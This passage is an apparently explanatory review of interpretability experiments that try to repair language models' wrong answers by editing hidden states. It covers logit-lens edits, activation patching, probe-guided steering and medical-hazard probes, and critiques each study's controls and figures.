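| Both | 85.6–96.7% |
| Random direction, same size as the first edit | 0.0–0.6% |

In a newer family, Qwen3, the first edit repaired 47.0% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85.4% at 14 billion.

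The repair rates are high largely because of how the edit is designed. It uses the answer key, and it raises support for the right token to a level at which the model usually outputs that token. The same formula applied to a wrong answer, such as Melbourne, might make the model give that answer nearly as often. A random direction is also a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it barely changes any particular token's logit. Applying the edit to wrong answers of the same type would be a stricter control.

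The edit also did not work better when the middle layers showed the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure where the logit lens could read the right answer in those layers with a failure where it could not, choosing pairs with similar margins. The edit repaired the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 6.8–16.3 points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. The high repair rate is therefore not evidence that the edit released answers that were already present inside the model but missing from its output.

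They also tested whether the errors occur because the readout favours common words whatever the question. The final hidden state, averaged over all questions, scored the wrong token above the right one in 67–82% of failures, and common tokens tended to score higher under this average. But removing the direction associated with word frequency repaired only 1.7–5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5–2.1% for a random edit.

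### The first token is not the whole answer

When Ruscio and Thompson raised the support while the models were writing, 82.7–92.5% of the failures began with the right token, but only 30.5–38.0% produced a fully correct answer. For example, many authors are called John, so a model that starts with the right first name may still add the wrong surname. Some of the fully correct answers were only one token long, so the edit supplied the whole answer.

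Such experiments are easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper normalized the final hidden state twice, which distorted every measurement at the readout. The top token computed from that state matched the model's own in only 16–88% of cases, compared with 96–100% after the correction. Raising the support almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's first token in the earlier version, but it repaired 90.7% of that model's failures in the corrected one. The prompts and the set of failures had also changed between versions. The researchers withdrew their claim that some models fail because the right answer has too little support and others because rival answers have too much. They would have caught the error before making any edits if they had checked that the extracted state reproduced the model's own logits.

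### Copying states between wordings

*Activation patching* copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Ruscio and Thompson used it on questions that a model answered correctly in one format, such as "Question: … Answer:", but got wrong in another, such as "Q: … A:". They copied parts of the successful run into the failing one at the last token of the prompt, then let the model run the rest of its computation. As a control, they copied the same parts from a successful run on a different question.

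| What they copied | Repaired, same fact | Repaired, different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers | 55.6–88.9% | 0–12.0% |
| Outputs of the late feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% |
| Outputs of the late attention blocks | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% |

The first row shows that the successful run usually has enough support for the right answer before the last quarter of the layers, so the format has usually made a difference before the readout in these pairs. Copying outputs from the middle layers repaired 39–74% of the failures, and copying from the early layers repaired 21–45%, which suggests that part of the difference arises even earlier. For attention, copying from the same fact was significantly better than copying from a different fact in only two of the eight models.

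These results don't locate the fault precisely, because copying the state at any point after the fault can also repair the answer. The different-fact control shows that the copied state carries information about this particular fact, but the successful run may already have computed the answer "Canberra" by that stage, so that the copy only transfers the finished answer. Copying the failing state into the successful run would be a useful second test. If this made the answer wrong, the difference between the states would be enough to cause the error as well as to repair it.

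There were only 18 to 45 such pairs for each of the eight models. Changing the format was enough to flip these answers, so their margins were probably smaller than those of most failures. The results may therefore not apply to facts that a model gets wrong in every format.

Edits can also create hidden states that the model never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Such a state can activate pathways that normally stay inactive, so the edit may correct the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Copying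 a whole hidden state reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the copied state still comes from a different prompt.

### Using a probe in place of the answer key

The edits described so far needed the right answer or a run that had produced it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) tried to repair answers without either. They trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the right option and one to predict the model's choice. They then changed the hidden state as little as possible to make the second probe's scores match the first's. If the first probe favours Canberra and the second favours Sydney, the edit moves the state until the second also favours Canberra.

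The table shows accuracy before and after the edit, which here covers six layers. BBQ tests for social bias, and this part concerns age.

| Model and test | Model alone | After the edit | First probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
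| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

The edit clearly changes what the models choose, but the first probe may not be measuring only knowledge. On about half of the BBQ questions, the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to decide. Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe predicted it in 38–51%. The probe could have learned from its training labels that this option is often correct, and the edit would then make the model favor it too.

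On four of the five tests of ordinary knowledge, including the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, the probe was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the model, so there was almost nothing to repair. Its largest lead was 3.4 points, on the humanities part of MMLU.

Changing the format could help far more than the edit. Qwen scored 91.6% on GSM8K without answer options and 47.8% on the multiple-choice version. When Park and colleagues applied the edit to free-form answers, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell slightly on GSM8K.

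### Medical hazards that a probe detects

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between a model's knowledge and its behaviour, and far less success in closing it. The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 messages and notes about patients, 144 of which described a hazard that required action. The model flagged 65 of those 144, or 45.1%. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers subtract the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points.

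That subtraction has no clear meaning, because an AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, while a detection rate counts verdicts at a single threshold. A good ranking can occur alongside poor verdicts, as with the logic questions, where one fitted threshold corrected most of a small model's errors. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points.

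Even this gap may be overstated, because the scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and did not match equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined program, the detection rate rose to 72.9% and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

The probe may also have had a shortcut, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would reach an AUC of 0.83. The probe already reached an AUC of 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so differences in wording may explain much of its success.

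Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named medical concepts that researchers can switch on or off. The other three used Qwen. One adjusted features extracted from the hidden state. The other two shifted the hidden state from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones, each at one of two neighbouring layers.

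| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: adjust hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
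| Qwen: shift at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

For Steerling, changing hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. For Qwen, the strong shifts worked better than the random direction at strength 5, which suggests that they changed something relevant. But the best of them still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and the researchers ran no random control at strength 10.

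The corrections are hard to interpret. The counts leave out new false alarms among the harmless cases, so a shift that only made the model recommend urgent care more often would look like a repair. An edit could also count as a correction by changing "contact the provider" to "call your doctor". The original verdicts came from sampling at a temperature of 1, while the shifted runs used greedy decoding, so the change of decoding rule may explain some of the equal gains and losses at strength 1.

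### When the probe is right but the edit fails

A failed repair can mean that the probe misread the hidden state, or that the edited layer has little control over the answer. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) included controls that separate these explanations. Each prompt contained random nouns paired with random actions, a block of distracting text, and a question about which action went with one noun. With eight pairs in the prompt, a probe found the right action in about 32% of the cases the models got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the actions in the prompt.

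In a version with six pairs, researchers shifted the hidden state from the action the model gave towards the one the probe had read, without using the answer key. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. However, the edit also made between 3% and 36% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

They then compared three other edits:

- **A random direction of the same size** repaired only 2–18% of the failures, so the direction mattered.
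- **A shift towards the right action**, taken from the answer key, repaired between 18% and 100%, depending on the model. The lowest figure came from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so even a perfect probe could not have repaired many of that model's answers at that layer.
- **A direct change to the final layer** repaired 99–100%, which confirmed that the software was applying the edits.

Editing Qwen's hazard features produced zero changes, a result that needs a check of this last kind because it is otherwise hard to tell an ineffective edit from a faulty one. The success of Ravulapalli and colleagues does not carry over directly to factual errors, because their prompts contained the answers and the models did not need to recall a stored fact.

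Even an accurate probe may give a poor direction for editing the model's internal state. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that perfectly separated real names from invented ones, but shifting the model's internal state along it led to more made-up answers.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared edits along the best probe direction with edits along the difference between the average states of two groups. They adjusted the strength of each edit so that both had the same effect on unrelated text. On TruthfulQA, the probe direction moved the margin between true and false answers 21–64% as much as the difference in averages did. For positive and negative sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

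Sadeghi and Becker also tested three models on PopQA questions where the greedy answer was wrong but at least one of five samples was right. There were only 71, 33 and 35 such questions for the three models. Pushing the hidden states towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers, while a random push corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. They conclude that the edits switched the models between nearly tied answers and did not retrieve the fact. Near-ties may also explain why some small edits solved mathematics problems that a model had missed in all six samples.

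The push towards "unknown" was better at producing "I don't know" replies. It raised their share by 18–44 percentage points among errors where no sample was right and the wrong answer kept changing, but by only 2–5 points when the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of the five samples.
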